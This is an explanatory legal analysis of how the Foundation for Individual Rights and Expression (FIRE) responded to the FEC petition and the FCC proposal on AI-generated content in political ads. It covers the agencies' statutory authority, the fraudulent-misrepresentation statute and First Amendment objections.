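# FIRE on the FEC and FCC proposals to regulate AI in political advertising

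## What the two agencies were asked to do, and what FIRE filed

In 2023 and 2024, two US agencies considered rules for political advertisements that use artificial intelligence (AI). The advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers and enforces federal campaign finance law, to apply an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation to deliberately deceptive deepfakes. A deepfake is realistic AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses and regulates broadcasters, proposed requiring an on-air announcement whenever a political ad contains AI-generated content, deceptive or not.

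The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a nonpartisan nonprofit, has defended free speech on American campuses since 1999 and in society at large since June 2022. FIRE (2024) opposed the FCC's proposal in a written comment of 19 September 2024. Its lawyers argued that Congress had never given the FCC the power to adopt such a rule. Even if it had, they wrote, the rule would conflict with the First Amendment by compelling speech, meaning it would force people to say what they otherwise would not. They also raised practical objections, chiefly that labeling every use of AI would mislead viewers about ads that contain nothing false. FIRE's position on the FEC petition is less clear because no FIRE filing on it is known.

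### The petition to the FEC

Agencies make rules under powers Congress gives them by statute. An outsider can file a petition for rulemaking, but the agency need not grant it. At the FEC, six commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, decide whether to open a rulemaking. The FEC's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), the notice that eventually closed this matter, lists what they may consider: the agency's legal authority, policy, whether it would be better to proceed case by case, whether Congress should change the statute, and the available resources.

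Public Citizen had to petition the FEC twice before the agency took up its request. It filed the first petition in May 2023, but on 22 June the commissioners split 3–3 on whether to invite public comment, so the agency took no action, according to Roll Call's *FEC deadlocks on whether to govern deepfake campaign ads* (2023). Dara Lindenbaum, the chair at the time, voted to invite comment but said she doubted the FEC had jurisdiction. She hoped that people who do not usually comment might have ideas for the agency or for Congress.

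On 13 July Public Citizen submitted a second petition, which Roll Call covered in *Group pushing FEC on deepfake ads submitting new petition* (2023). This time the group identified the statute it relied on, 52 U.S.C. § 30124, and explained why it thought the FEC did have jurisdiction, according to Swenson's Associated Press report, *FEC moves toward potentially regulating AI deepfakes in campaign ads* (2023). On 10 August the commissioners voted unanimously to take comment, but they had not agreed on the merits. Allen Dickerson, a Republican commissioner, said at the meeting that he remained unconvinced of the agency's authority.

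Public Citizen wanted the FEC to amend its regulation on fraudulent misrepresentation to say that the ban applies to candidates or their agents who fraudulently misrepresent other candidates or parties "through deliberately false AI-generated content". A campaign could avoid the ban by disclosing clearly and conspicuously in the ad that AI had generated the content and that the events were not real. The petition therefore also included a disclosure provision, but only as a way to avoid liability for one kind of ad, not as a general duty.

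Two ads from the 2024 Republican primary show how far such a rule would have reached. In June 2023 Ron DeSantis's campaign released an attack ad with AI-generated images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the infectious disease expert. This was the sort of conduct Public Citizen was complaining about, since a candidate's campaign had put an opponent in a scene that never happened. The second ad came from Never Back Down, a political committee that supported DeSantis but was separate from his campaign. It used a voice-cloning tool to make Trump seem to read aloud one of his own social media posts. Swenson noted that the rule would not cover the second ad, and Lisa Gilbert, Public Citizen's executive vice president, conceded that the statute does not extend to outside groups of this kind.

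The comment period ran from 16 August to 16 October 2023, a deadline Garr (2023) announced on the FEC's website in *Comments sought on amending regulation to include deliberately deceptive Artificial Intelligence*. The FEC received more than 2,000 comments from members of Congress, party committees, advocacy groups and private citizens. The commissioners then spent most of a year considering them.

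On 19 September 2024 the FEC decided against a rulemaking, by a vote of 5–1 according to Torchinsky and Roberts in *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*. The same day it adopted an interpretive rule, which states how an agency reads existing law. Under this rule, according to the FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024), the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies regardless of the technology used. The rule did not settle how many deepfake ads the ban covers.

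### The FCC's proposal

A notice of proposed rulemaking comes later than a petition. By then the agency has decided that it may want a rule, and it publishes a draft along with its questions. Anyone may then file a written comment, and there is usually a second round in which people reply to each other's comments. The commissioners vote on a final rule after that. FIRE's comment to the FCC in 2024 could be as detailed as it is partly because commenters had proposed wording to respond to, while those who wrote to the FEC in 2023 were arguing about whether it should begin a rulemaking.

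FCC chair Jessica Rosenworcel announced on 22 May 2024 that she had sent a draft proposal to her fellow commissioners. The FCC's *Chairwoman Rosenworcel Unveils First Step in New AI Transparency Effort* (2024) stressed that the draft proposed only disclosure of AI content, not a ban. The two Republican commissioners, Brendan Carr and Nathan Simington, immediately objected. TV Technology's *FCC Takes First Step in Effort to Require Disclosure of AI-Generated Content* quotes Carr calling the plan "a recipe for chaos". The FCC adopted the notice on 10 July in what the law firm Pillsbury described as a 3–2 party-line vote, released it on 25 July, and published it in the Federal Register on 5 August.

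The FCC first set deadlines of 4 September for comments and 19 September for replies. It moved them to 19 September and 11 October after the National Association of Broadcasters and the Motion Picture Association asked for more time. Radio World's *FCC Extends Time to Comment on Political AI Disclosure* pointed out that a rule was now unlikely to be ready for the November election, because replies were due about 25 days before it. FIRE filed on the last day for comments.

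#### What a station would have to do

Under the FCC's proposal (Federal Register, 2024), when a station agrees to air a political ad, it would tell the buyer that the station must make an on-air disclosure for any ad with AI-generated content, and ask whether this ad has any. The FCC called this a "simple inquiry". The station would not have to inspect the ad or run detection software on it, and if the buyer answered no, the station would make no disclosure.

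If the buyer answered yes, the station would air an announcement immediately before the ad or during it. The announcement would say, in words set by the FCC, that the message "contains information generated in whole or in part by artificial intelligence". On radio, someone would have to speak these words clearly and at an understandable speed. A television station could have them spoken or show them on screen for at least four seconds, in letters at least four percent of the picture's height.

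The station would also put a notice with the same wording in its political file, the online public record where stations log requests to buy political airtime. The file exists so that rival candidates can claim equal opportunities and the public can see who is paying. Stations have kept such records under FCC rules for more than 80 years, and federal statute has required the file since 2002. Adding an AI notice to this existing file would be a much smaller demand on stations than the announcement.

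The FCC asked for comment on several questions it had not settled. It had not decided what should happen if the buyer never replies, or whether a station must ask again, or insert the announcement itself, after a credible third party says that an ad contains AI content the buyer did not disclose. It also had not decided what to do about ads that arrive inside network or syndicated programmes, where the local station has no contact with the buyer and may have no practical way to insert an announcement. The third-party question matters most for FIRE's case, because FIRE predicts that campaigns would use complaints about AI to attack each other, and the proposal did not specify how much a station would have to do in response to a complaint.

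#### What the proposal covered

The duty depended on how the FCC defined AI-generated content. Its proposed definition covered any image, audio or video "generated using computational technology or other machine-based system" that depicts a person's appearance, speech or conduct, or an event, circumstance or situation. It specifically included AI voices that sound human and AI actors who look human.

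This definition is broad. It applies whether or not the depiction is false, shows a real person, or would fool anyone. Read literally, "computational technology" might even include ordinary computer animation made without machine learning. FIRE told the FCC that a campaign would have to disclose the use of AI to edit sound or sharpen a picture, but it is arguable whether real footage becomes "generated" content once software has cleaned it up. The words "in whole or in part" in the announcement support FIRE's reading. The FCC invited alternative definitions, so the scope could have changed before any final rule.

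The proposal covered candidate ads, which legally qualified candidates or their campaigns place, and issue ads, which are political messages from anyone else. It applied to state and federal races. The duty applied to radio and television stations, and to cable operators, satellite television providers and satellite radio licensees for programming under their exclusive control. It also applied to holders of a permit under section 325(c) of the Communications Act, who produce programmes in a US studio and send them to a foreign station whose signal reaches the United States.

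The FCC's proposal did not cover online advertising. Carr stressed this gap, and S&P Global (2024) quoted him saying that the FCC was "legally powerless" to adopt uniform rules across technologies. It also reported that broadcasters and film studios worried advertisers might move to platforms with no disclosure duty.

The FCC said its plan would complement the FEC petition, and the two overlap less than their shared subject suggests. The petition would have covered a federal candidate who posted a fake video of an opponent online, but the FCC plan would not have. If an advocacy group bought television time for an ad on a state issue and included an honest AI-generated illustration, only the FCC plan would have applied.

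### What FIRE wrote

FIRE's main document is its comment of 19 September 2024 in the FCC's docket, MB 24-211. Four of its staff signed it: Robert Corn-Revere, chief counsel; Ronnie London, general counsel; Aaron Terr, director of public advocacy; and John Coleman, legislative counsel. The comment reads like a legal brief, with 52 notes. In it, FIRE asks the FCC to withdraw the proposal and does not offer a narrower definition as a fallback, though it says that a duty on political speakers would be less restrictive than one on the stations that carry their ads.

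FIRE objected that the FEC was "already considering the issue" and noted that the FEC was due to take up an AI proposal that day. The FEC did so and ended its consideration, so the two agencies were no longer working on the same problem at once. This did not affect FIRE's underlying claim that Congress put the FEC, not the FCC, in charge of campaign communications.

The second document, FIRE's *Deepfakes, democracy, and the perils of regulating new communications technologies*, is an unsigned explainer for general readers, last updated on 11 October 2024. It answers common legal questions about deepfakes ahead of the presidential election. Most of it criticizes state laws, chiefly Minnesota's and California's. One passage, on mandatory disclosure, discusses the FCC's proposal, which FIRE says it opposed partly because the definition would cover innocuous and beneficial uses of AI. The explainer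 also quotes a letter in which FIRE and other groups opposed two AI bills in Congress. It is useful mainly for showing what FIRE would rely on instead of new rules: counterspeech, media literacy, better detection tools, and existing law on fraud and defamation.

In *Greg Lukianoff testimony before the House Judiciary Committee, February 6, 2024*, Lukianoff (2024), FIRE's president and chief executive, addressed the committee's Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government. According to FIRE's *Greg Lukianoff testifies before Congress on ‘chilling threat’ to free speech*, he discussed the risk that AI and its regulation pose to freedom of speech and to the creation of knowledge. He testified more than three months before Rosenworcel announced her plan, so he was not responding to it. FIRE's lawyers cite the testimony in a note to the FCC comment for its general warning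 that government should move cautiously in this area.

Searches turned up no FIRE comment in the docket for the FEC petition, REG 2023-02, and no FIRE article about the petition. A comment may still exist, since the docket holds more than 2,000. *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey on Notification of Disposition*, in which the FEC's 2024 chairman explained his vote, cites twelve commenters by name. FIRE is not among them, but that is weak evidence given how many people commented. FIRE's own writing is better evidence that it did not file. When its lawyers described the FEC proceeding to the FCC, they cited a broadcast law blog, and they would probably have mentioned their own comment if they had filed one. The October explainer does not mention the petition.

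The Institute for Free Speech, a separate organisation with a similar name, did file with the FEC. Its *REG 2023-02* (2024) is a letter of 31 January 2024 asking the agency to accept late comments on the petition. The Institute's arguments are not FIRE's, and readers can only infer FIRE's view of the petition from what FIRE wrote about the FCC and about deepfake laws in general.

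## Whether the federal ban on fraudulent misrepresentation covers deepfake ads

Public Citizen's petition depended on 52 U.S.C. § 30124, which contains two bans. Paragraph (a) applies only to candidates for federal office and their employees and agents. It bars them from fraudulently presenting themselves, or a group they control, as speaking, writing or acting for another candidate or a party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. Paragraph (b) applies to everyone, but it bars only posing as acting for a candidate or party in order to solicit money.

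The fundraising ban is the easier one to apply to AI. In *FEC v. Novacek* (2010), which Cooksey cites in the concurring statement on the petition, a federal court in Texas ruled against the founder of the Republican Victory Committee, who had raised nearly $50,000 by falsely presenting the group as an official representative of the Republican Party. A scammer who cloned a candidate's voice to ask for donations would be doing much the same thing, and paragraph (b) would apply whether or not the scammer worked for a campaign. Public Citizen wanted the FEC to apply paragraph (a) to attack ads, which is harder.

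### Public Citizen's argument

Public Citizen (2023) gave its fullest reasoning in a comment of 11 October 2023 on its own petition. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A deceptive deepfake shows an opponent saying or doing something that the opponent never said or did.
2. A candidate who puts out such a deepfake is speaking or acting "for" the opponent, while hiding who the real speaker is.
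3. The candidate does this to deceive voters and damage the opponent.
4. So § 30124(a) already prohibits it, unless the ad clearly discloses the fake, or the deepfake is a parody that is not meant to deceive and does not.

The exceptions follow from the argument itself, since without deception there is no fraud.

Public Citizen also tried to meet a narrow test that Lee Goodman, a Republican commissioner, had published in 2018. Under Goodman's test, a violation requires a misrepresentation of who is speaking, the lack of an adequate disclaimer, a message that a reasonable person would believe, and an intent to deceive. An ad that correctly names its sponsor would normally be allowed under this test, but Public Citizen argued that naming the sponsor is not enough when the ad is a deepfake. If Jones posts a fake video of Smith saying that the sun revolves around the earth, viewers who know that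 Jones posted it will still think Smith said it. Only a label stating that the video is fake would correct that belief.

Public Citizen acknowledged that covering outside groups would require legislation, but it still thought the rule worthwhile because many of the abuses so far in the 2024 campaign had come from candidates and their agents.

### Lying about an opponent and posing as one

The argument is weakest where it equates depicting an opponent speaking with speaking on that opponent's behalf. In enforcement cases, the FEC has treated paragraph (a) as a ban on lying about who is behind a message, and has generally left lies about what an opponent said or did to other law.

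The wording of the statute favors the FEC. It prohibits a candidate from misrepresenting "himself" as acting for someone else, while Public Citizen's proposed regulation would have applied when candidates "fraudulently misrepresent other candidates". A candidate can misrepresent an opponent, for instance by inventing a voting record, without pretending to be the opponent or to work for them.

Cooksey collects the cases on each side of this distinction. In 2000 the campaign of Matta Tuchman, a Republican running for Congress in California, mailed a letter attacking the Democratic candidate. It prominently displayed the letterhead and return address of the Orange County Democrats, and only very small print on the back flap of the envelope indicated its real source. The FEC found reason to believe that the campaign had violated the ban, the finding it needs to proceed with enforcement. In 2014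 it dismissed the same charge against Doug LaMalfa's campaign over a website that damaged another candidate, Aanestad. The FEC reasoned that a violation would have required presenting the website as Aanestad's, and nothing on it suggested that it was.

Neither case, as Cooksey describes them, involved a fabricated recording. A 1993 matter is a closer precedent. The NRCC, the House Republicans' campaign committee, sent a mailer that falsely attributed statements to a candidate but identified its real source. The FEC found no fraud under the statute. But the mailer was satirical, so Public Citizen's parody exception would probably have protected it too, and the case does not settle whether the ban covers a fake that is meant to be believed.

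The FEC's 2002 explanation of its regulation gives Public Citizen some support. The FEC used the example of a candidate who distributes letters containing damaging statements about an opponent and fraudulently attributes them to that opponent. The modern equivalent would be a fake video that Jones's staff released through an account posing as Smith's, which would violate paragraph (a) on any reading. The dispute is over a deepfake in an ad that viewers know comes from Jones. Such an ad deceives viewers about what Smith said, but the statute concerns deception about who is addressing them.

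The DeSantis campaign's images of Trump hugging Fauci are an ad of this kind. Paragraph (a) binds the campaign, and the hug never happened. The images were presumably meant to lose Trump votes, which fits the FEC's definition of "damaging" as intended to suppress votes for the candidate misrepresented. But the campaign posted the images itself, in an attack on Trump, and did not pretend to be acting for him. According to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns*, the Republican National Committee argued to the FEC that the images were lawful so long as the DeSantis campaign did not impersonate Trump or claim to act for his campaign.

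Public Citizen has to argue that depicting Trump doing something is "acting for" him, which strains the phrase. That reading would also cover fakes made without AI. Cooksey recalls that in 1950 Senator Joseph McCarthy's staff circulated a composite photograph of Senator Millard Tydings apparently talking with a former leader of the American Communist Party. If the Trump images count as acting for an opponent, a similar doctored photograph from a candidate would seem to count too.

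### What FIRE's views imply for the petition

FIRE's published work addresses this dispute only indirectly. In its October 2024 explainer, FIRE wrote that the First Amendment has no general exception for misinformation or disinformation, because the government could easily abuse one to suppress dissent. It accepted that some deepfakes are already unlawful. A person whose reputation suffers because a deepfake intentionally deceived people about what they did may be able to sue for defamation or false light (a related claim about misleading portrayals). Using a deepfake to take someone's money can be fraud. FIRE's example is a Hong Kong finance worker whom scammers tricked into transferring $25 million by impersonating the company's chief financial officer on a video call. FIRE thinks existing laws address these harms better than new laws that single out a technology.

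FIRE's lawyers also told the FCC that campaign communications were the FEC's responsibility. That does not commit FIRE to a broad reading of the FEC's statute, and one can infer that it would probably have opposed Public Citizen's reading of § 30124. FIRE describes fraud as generally meaning deception to get money or something else of material value. That description fits paragraph (b) much better than it fits an attack ad aimed at voters. FIRE also criticized a Minnesota law against deepfakes made to "injure" a candidate, asking what it means to injure a politician. One could ask the same about "damaging" in paragraph (a) if the FEC no longer required impersonation.

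FIRE's other complaints about deepfake laws would have been weaker objections to Public Citizen's proposed rule. FIRE faults such laws for ignoring intent, lacking a parody exception, and requiring labels on harmless uses of AI. The rule would have required intent, exempted parody, and not covered harmless uses.

Defamation law is hard to rely on in practice because a lawsuit is unlikely to finish before the election. Public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A candidate who commissions a fake video of an opponent may well meet that standard, but the ruling would probably come too late. Public Citizen added that a candidate's denial is weak against a convincing recording because voters must weigh it against what they saw and heard. These problems are a reason for Congress to consider a new law,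 but they do not change what § 30124 covers.

Two other defenders of free speech did address the petition directly. One, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2023), wrote to the FEC on 6 November 2023 that a violation depends on the source of a communication and not its content. It thought that an ad with a fake video of an opponent appearing to condone police brutality, for example, was unlikely to break the law. The ACLU did not ask the FEC to reject the petition outright, but it asked that any rule require both an intent to deceive and a likelihood of deceiving a person of ordinary prudence. Public Citizen had said that intent "should be presumed" for deceptive deepfakes, and the ACLU argued that the Constitution does not allow this for speech about public figures. It also wanted parody to be exempt from any disclaimer, since a label can spoil the joke.

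The Institute for Free Speech wanted the petition denied. It argued that Public Citizen was describing defamation, which the FEC has no power to regulate, and that the two commissioners' statements attached to the petition as precedent were about the fundraising ban. It also argued that "damaging" would be unconstitutionally vague once separated from impersonation. One example it gave was a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, released by a super PAC that supported him. The Institute asked how the FEC could decide whether the chatbot damaged Phillips if it misstated his positions. That is a fair question about the meaning of "damaging," but the chatbot is a poor example of the rule's reach because paragraph (a) does not bind an independent super PAC.

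### What the FEC decided

The three Republican commissioners, Cooksey, Dickerson and Trey Trainor, proposed rejecting the petition in August 2024. One reason they gave was that the FEC lacked statutory authority, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). On 10 September, Dickerson and Trainor joined two Democrats, Dara Lindenbaum and Shana Broussard, in offering a different draft and an interpretive rule, according to the agenda for the FEC's *September 19, 2024 open meeting* (2024). Torchinsky and Roberts report that the commission voted 3–1 with two abstentions at that meeting, then adopted the compromise in 5–1 votes. The earlier vote was probably on the Republican draft, which would have needed four votes to pass.

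The change of draft matters because the adopted notice does not state that the FEC lacks authority. The FEC wrote only that the statute is "technology neutral" and that it would apply the statute to particular technologies case by case. Individual commissioners concluded that the petition asked for more than the law allows, but the agency as a body did not.

The FEC's 2024 interpretive rule, *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority*, leans towards the narrow reading. Under it, the legal question is whether someone fraudulently presents themselves as acting for another candidate or party, using AI, forged signatures, altered documents "or any other means". The FEC did not say whether a candidate who deepfakes an opponent in an openly sponsored ad is doing this. The rule binds neither the public nor the FEC, so a later commission could take a different view.

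Cooksey's concurring statement went much further. Besides the limits of § 30124, Cooksey cited the FEC's lack of technical expertise and the scarcity of evidence, since the agency had not considered any enforcement matters or advisory opinions involving AI. Cooksey also thought a ban on deceptive AI ads would probably fail First Amendment review. Cooksey's weakest argument about authority was that the bills then before Congress were a sign that the FEC lacked the power to act. Some of those bills would have applied to anyone who distributed a deceptive deepfake, and Congress might well want such a law even if paragraph (a) already covered candidates.

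In the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence is free speech, let's treat it that way* (2024), Trainor agreed that the FEC could not police general untruthfulness in ads, but wrote that it would keep pursuing people who falsely claim to act for a candidate, including when they use AI. According to Gersony's *FEC says it doesn't have authority to regulate AI content* (2023), Dickerson said in June 2023 that the FEC had asked Congress, with Dickerson's "full support", to expand its jurisdiction on this point. Someone could therefore oppose the petition and still support a new statute.

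The Democratic commissioners disagreed. Lindenbaum and Broussard (2024) wrote in *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard* that the interpretive rule gave the clarity people had asked for, and that they hoped Congress would pass more comprehensive legislation. Ellen Weintraub, the vice chair, cast the only vote against the compromise. According to The Regulatory Review, she accepted that the statute was limited but thought the FEC could still have answered useful questions within those limits, such as how to identify a fraudulent misrepresentation and what effect a disclaimer has.

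### Enforcement since 2024

The FEC is not known to have applied the interpretive rule to an AI ad, and for most of the time since issuing the rule, it could not have. The FEC needs four commissioners to open an investigation or penalize a violation, and it lost its quorum in spring 2025 after two Republicans resigned and President Trump fired Weintraub, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). Trainor left five months later, so only Lindenbaum and Broussard remained. The FEC had no quorum for the 2026 midterm elections.

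During that campaign, Rebecca Cooke, a Democrat, accused Representative Derrick Van Orden, a Wisconsin Republican, of producing deepfake ads about her, the kind of dispute Public Citizen had in mind. Walker (2026) reported in October, in *Dem Candidate Sends “Cease and Desist” Order to Republican Over Deepfake Ads*, that Cooke responded with a cease-and-desist letter. The Institute for Free Speech had told the FEC that such a letter was the normal remedy for a false attack ad.

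Greenwood reported on 7 December 2026 that the Senate was expected to confirm two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, that evening, which would restore the quorum. The commissioners would then face a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, about a third of them close to the five-year time limit for seeking civil penalties.

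## Whether the FCC had the power to require AI disclosures

A federal agency has only the powers Congress gives it. The Supreme Court applied this principle to the FCC in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), and nobody in the AI dispute denied the principle. FIRE argued that no provision the FCC cited in the Communications Act of 1934, which created the agency, allowed it to make stations announce that a political ad contains AI-generated content.

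### The FCC's general powers

The FCC relied mainly on § 303(r), according to a summary of the proposal on Publicnow. This provision lets it make rules in the public interest that are "necessary to carry out the provisions of this chapter", meaning the Act. The FCC reasoned that broadcasters must serve the public interest in return for their licences. It said in the Federal Register that it has long expected them to take reasonable measures against false, misleading or deceptive material, including in ads. Telling viewers about AI content would serve the same purpose.

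FIRE relied mainly on *Motion Picture Association of America v. FCC* (*MPAA*), decided in 2002. The FCC had ordered television broadcasters to provide video description, a spoken account of what is on screen for blind viewers, although Congress had asked it only for a report. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, struck the order down. It held that the FCC needs authority from another provision of the Communications Act before it can consider, under § 303(r), whether a rule is in the public interest. The court insisted on a clear grant of authority because rules about programme content "invariably raise First Amendment issues".

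The Institute for Free Speech's *Comments on Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024) reached the same conclusion from the wording of § 303(r), which gives the FCC power to carry out other provisions and therefore requires another provision to carry out. FIRE applied this reasoning to the licensing provisions the FCC also cited, which likewise refer to the public interest without mentioning AI or disclosure.

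This is FIRE's strongest argument. The FCC could have replied that video description required programmers to write a second script, while the AI announcement was a single standard sentence. A court might accept that one sentence was too minor to count as regulating content. But the announcement would still be a government-written message about a political ad, and the *MPAA* court's reading of § 303(r) did not depend on the length of the script. Public Citizen told the FCC in its comment that § 303(r) gave "ample authority" for the rule, but it did not address *MPAA*.

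The FCC's authority over cable was even harder to justify. The FCC acknowledged that § 303(r) does not cover cable operators' own programming and asked whether another provision might. FIRE pointed out that § 544(f) bars federal agencies from imposing requirements on the content of cable services unless the Act expressly provides for them.

FIRE also cited *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2024, shortly before the FCC adopted its proposal. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. After *Loper Bright*, judges must decide for themselves what the statute means. If it gives the agency discretion, they respect that discretion but determine its limits. The decision removed an advantage the FCC might have had in court, though FIRE's case did not depend on it.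 The D.C. Circuit had ruled against the FCC in *MPAA* and in two later cases that FIRE cited, from 2005 and 2022, while *Chevron* still applied.

### What the specific provisions cover

If § 303(r) was not enough, the FCC needed a more specific provision. Two were plausible candidates.

Under § 317, a station that receives money or anything else of value for airing material must tell the audience who paid. The aim, in words the FCC quoted, is to protect the audience's right to know "by whom it is being persuaded". An AI label instead tells viewers how an ad was made, so § 317 is a weaker basis for requiring one than its existing use on political ads might suggest.

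FIRE added that the D.C. Circuit had refused to let the FCC extend § 317 in *National Association of Broadcasters v. FCC* (2022). The FCC wanted stations to check government sources to find out whether a foreign government was behind a programme, but the court held that Congress had required stations only to ask their employees and the people they deal with directly. The AI proposal required less investigation, because a station would normally just ask the buyer, but the case did not support adding a new subject to the list of things a station must disclose.

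The other provision, § 315, covers political broadcasting. A station that lets one candidate use its airtime must offer rivals an equal opportunity. The Congressional Research Service notes that appearances in genuine news programmes do not trigger this duty. The station also has "no power of censorship" over what a candidate broadcasts. Other parts of the section govern the rates candidates pay and the records stations keep, and § 315(d) requires the FCC to make "appropriate rules" to carry out the section.

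FIRE's best precedent, *MPAA*, was awkward for it on this point because the court listed § 315 among the provisions in which Congress had clearly given the FCC authority over content. FIRE conceded this in a footnote but answered that authority over some aspects of candidate ads does not include authority to require AI disclosures. That seems right, since a power to make rules about equal airtime is not a power to make any rule about candidates' ads. But *MPAA* alone cannot settle whether the FCC could require disclosures on candidate ads, because the FCC was not relying only on its general powers there.

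FIRE went further and called the ban on censorship "fatal" to the FCC's use of § 315. This claim is too strong, because the ban restrains stations and does not necessarily stop the FCC from requiring an announcement from every station. Stations already identify the sponsors of candidate ads under § 317, and that does not count as censorship. FIRE has a stronger argument that § 315 does not grant the power to require an AI label.

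The FCC cited *South Arkansas Radio* (1990), in which its staff had allowed stations to attach "content neutral disclaimers" to candidate ads, to argue that a label would not be censorship. FIRE replied that the ruling was only a preliminary notice of a penalty and that the final order did not mention the point. More importantly, FIRE said, the staff had allowed disclaimers only if a station put them on every candidate's ads, so that it could not disparage only some candidates. The AI announcement would appear only on some ads, and FIRE thought viewers would take it as a warning.

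Public Citizen defended the FCC's reading by arguing that the label would not stop any ad from airing or discriminate by viewpoint. Both points are true, but neither meets the condition in *South Arkansas Radio*. The FCC would have had to argue that a rule triggered by AI use is as neutral as a disclaimer on every ad.

FIRE dismissed § 312(a)(7), which the FCC also cited, as merely a penalty for violating § 315. This is imprecise, because the provision separately requires broadcasters to give candidates for federal office reasonable access to airtime. But a candidate's right to buy airtime does not imply that the FCC can require labels on what the candidate airs, so the mistake does not affect FIRE's conclusion.

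The Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002 also offered little support for the FCC's authority. ArentFox Schiff's *FCC Chairwoman Circulates Proposed Rulemaking Requiring Disclosure of AI-Generated Content* named the act as the source of that authority when Rosenworcel announced the plan. Carr (2024) replied in *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting* that the act only requires the FCC to compile information about certain election ads that the FEC may regulate.

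#### Issue ads and the political file

The FCC's case was weakest for issue ads. Apart from its record-keeping requirements, § 315 is about candidates. The FCC admitted in its notice that this suggested the agency could require on-air disclosures "only for candidate ads". It asked for comment on the point but proposed to cover issue ads too. FIRE also cited *CBS v. Democratic National Committee* (1973), in which the Supreme Court treated the handling of political issue ads as a journalistic judgment that Congress had left to stations.

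The ban on censorship does not protect issue ads, so a station may refuse one or insist on a label. FIRE's objection about interference therefore does not apply to these ads, but its objection that the FCC lacks authority is stronger for them.

The proposed notice in a station's political file deserves separate treatment, which FIRE did not give it. The statute that requires the file covers candidate ads and ads on political matters of national importance, so here the FCC did have a provision to carry out. The Institute for Free Speech objected that § 315(e)(2) lists what the record must contain, such as the price, the time of broadcast and the buyer's name, but not AI. It inferred that Congress meant to exclude anything not listed.

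That inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Congress had no reason to consider AI-generated ads when it wrote the list, and the FCC's rules on political files are much older than the statute. The file notice for candidates and national issues probably had the best chance of any part of the proposal of surviving a challenge to the FCC's authority.

### A candidate who will not answer

FIRE and Carr both argued that the rule would put broadcasters in an impossible position. For example, a local station might ask a Senate campaign whether its ad contains AI-generated content, and the campaign might decline to say.

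The station cannot safely reject the ad because it owes a federal candidate reasonable access, and also an equal opportunity if the candidate's opponent has already bought time. It cannot edit out a suspicious passage either. In *Farmers Educational and Cooperative Union v. WDAY* (1959), the Supreme Court held that a station may not remove even defamatory statements from a candidate's broadcast. Because the station has no choice, the Court also held that the victim cannot sue it for defamation.

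*Becker v. FCC* (1996) extends the protection to less obvious forms of interference. The FCC had allowed stations to move a candidate's graphic anti-abortion ads to late night, when fewer children would be watching. The D.C. Circuit overturned that decision because the move would have pushed the candidate to soften the message or lose much of the audience. The court also quoted an earlier FCC ruling that a station may not require a candidate to promise to cover its legal costs if the ad leads to a lawsuit. Requiring a candidate to answer a question about AI before the ad can run looks rather similar.

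The station could add the AI announcement as a precaution, but it does not know whether the announcement is true, and a false one would cast doubt on a candidate's genuine footage. Airing the ad without the announcement may break the FCC's rule.

The FCC could have removed this dilemma. Its proposal did not specify what a station must do when the buyer does not reply, and a final rule could have said that the station's duty ends once it has asked. But any campaign could then avoid the label by not replying, and presumably the campaigns with the most to hide would do so.

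Third-party complaints would have been harder to resolve. Public Citizen wanted a station to attach the label if it received compelling evidence that an ad contained undisclosed AI content, such as a statement from the person depicted that the events never happened. The station would then have to judge a dispute between two campaigns and label one side's ad over that side's objection. This is difficult to reconcile with *Becker*, at least without a new statute.

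Public Citizen also asked the FCC, if it could not finish the rule before the election, to declare separately that neutral AI disclaimers are not censorship under § 315(a). Most state deepfake laws exempt broadcasters because legislators think federal law overrides them, and broadcasters believe they may not label a candidate's ad even when they are certain it is fake. This narrower declaration would have interpreted an existing ban without creating a new duty, so FIRE's argument that the FCC lacked authority would have been weaker against it. The objection based on *South Arkansas Radio* would have remained, and after *Loper Bright* a court would not have had to accept the FCC's interpretation.

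### Whether the field belongs to the FEC

FIRE also argued that the FCC was regulating in the FEC's field. It adopted Carr's view that Congress had given the FEC exclusive authority over the Federal Election Campaign Act, including its disclosure requirements for political ads on television and radio. The FEC's leaders disagreed about the limits of its authority. Cooksey had made the same claim as Carr in a letter to Rosenworcel on 3 June 2024, but Weintraub wrote to her three days later that the two agencies should proceed in a complementary way.

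The claim that the FEC has exclusive authority over political advertising goes too far, because its exclusive authority covers only civil enforcement of one statute. The FCC already enforces sponsorship rules for many ads that also carry an FEC disclaimer. The FCC replied that its rule would bind stations and cover state candidates and issue ads, none of which the FEC petition reached.

The Center for American Progress' *Comment In the Matter of Disclosure and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (2024) listed ads that the FEC's disclaimer rules do not cover: nonprofits' ads for or against ballot measures, ads that urge viewers to call a member of Congress about a bill and air well before an election, and local candidates' ads. All of these are subject to the FCC's sponsorship rules when they run on television or radio.

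In their dissents, Carr and Simington relied on *Galliano v. United States Postal Service* (1988). The Postal Service had acted against a political committee over allegedly deceptive fundraising letters. The D.C. Circuit, in an opinion by then-Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, called the FEC the "exclusive administrative arbiter" of questions about the names and disclaimers of organisations "soliciting political contributions". Carr omitted the reference to soliciting contributions and applied "exclusive administrative arbiter" to political communications in general.

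The Center for American Progress noted that the court's next sentence limits the holding. It says that the Postal Service keeps its power to act against false claims where the campaign finance statute does not specifically regulate the statement. Since that statute has no rule on AI content, *Galliano* seems to allow other agencies to act.

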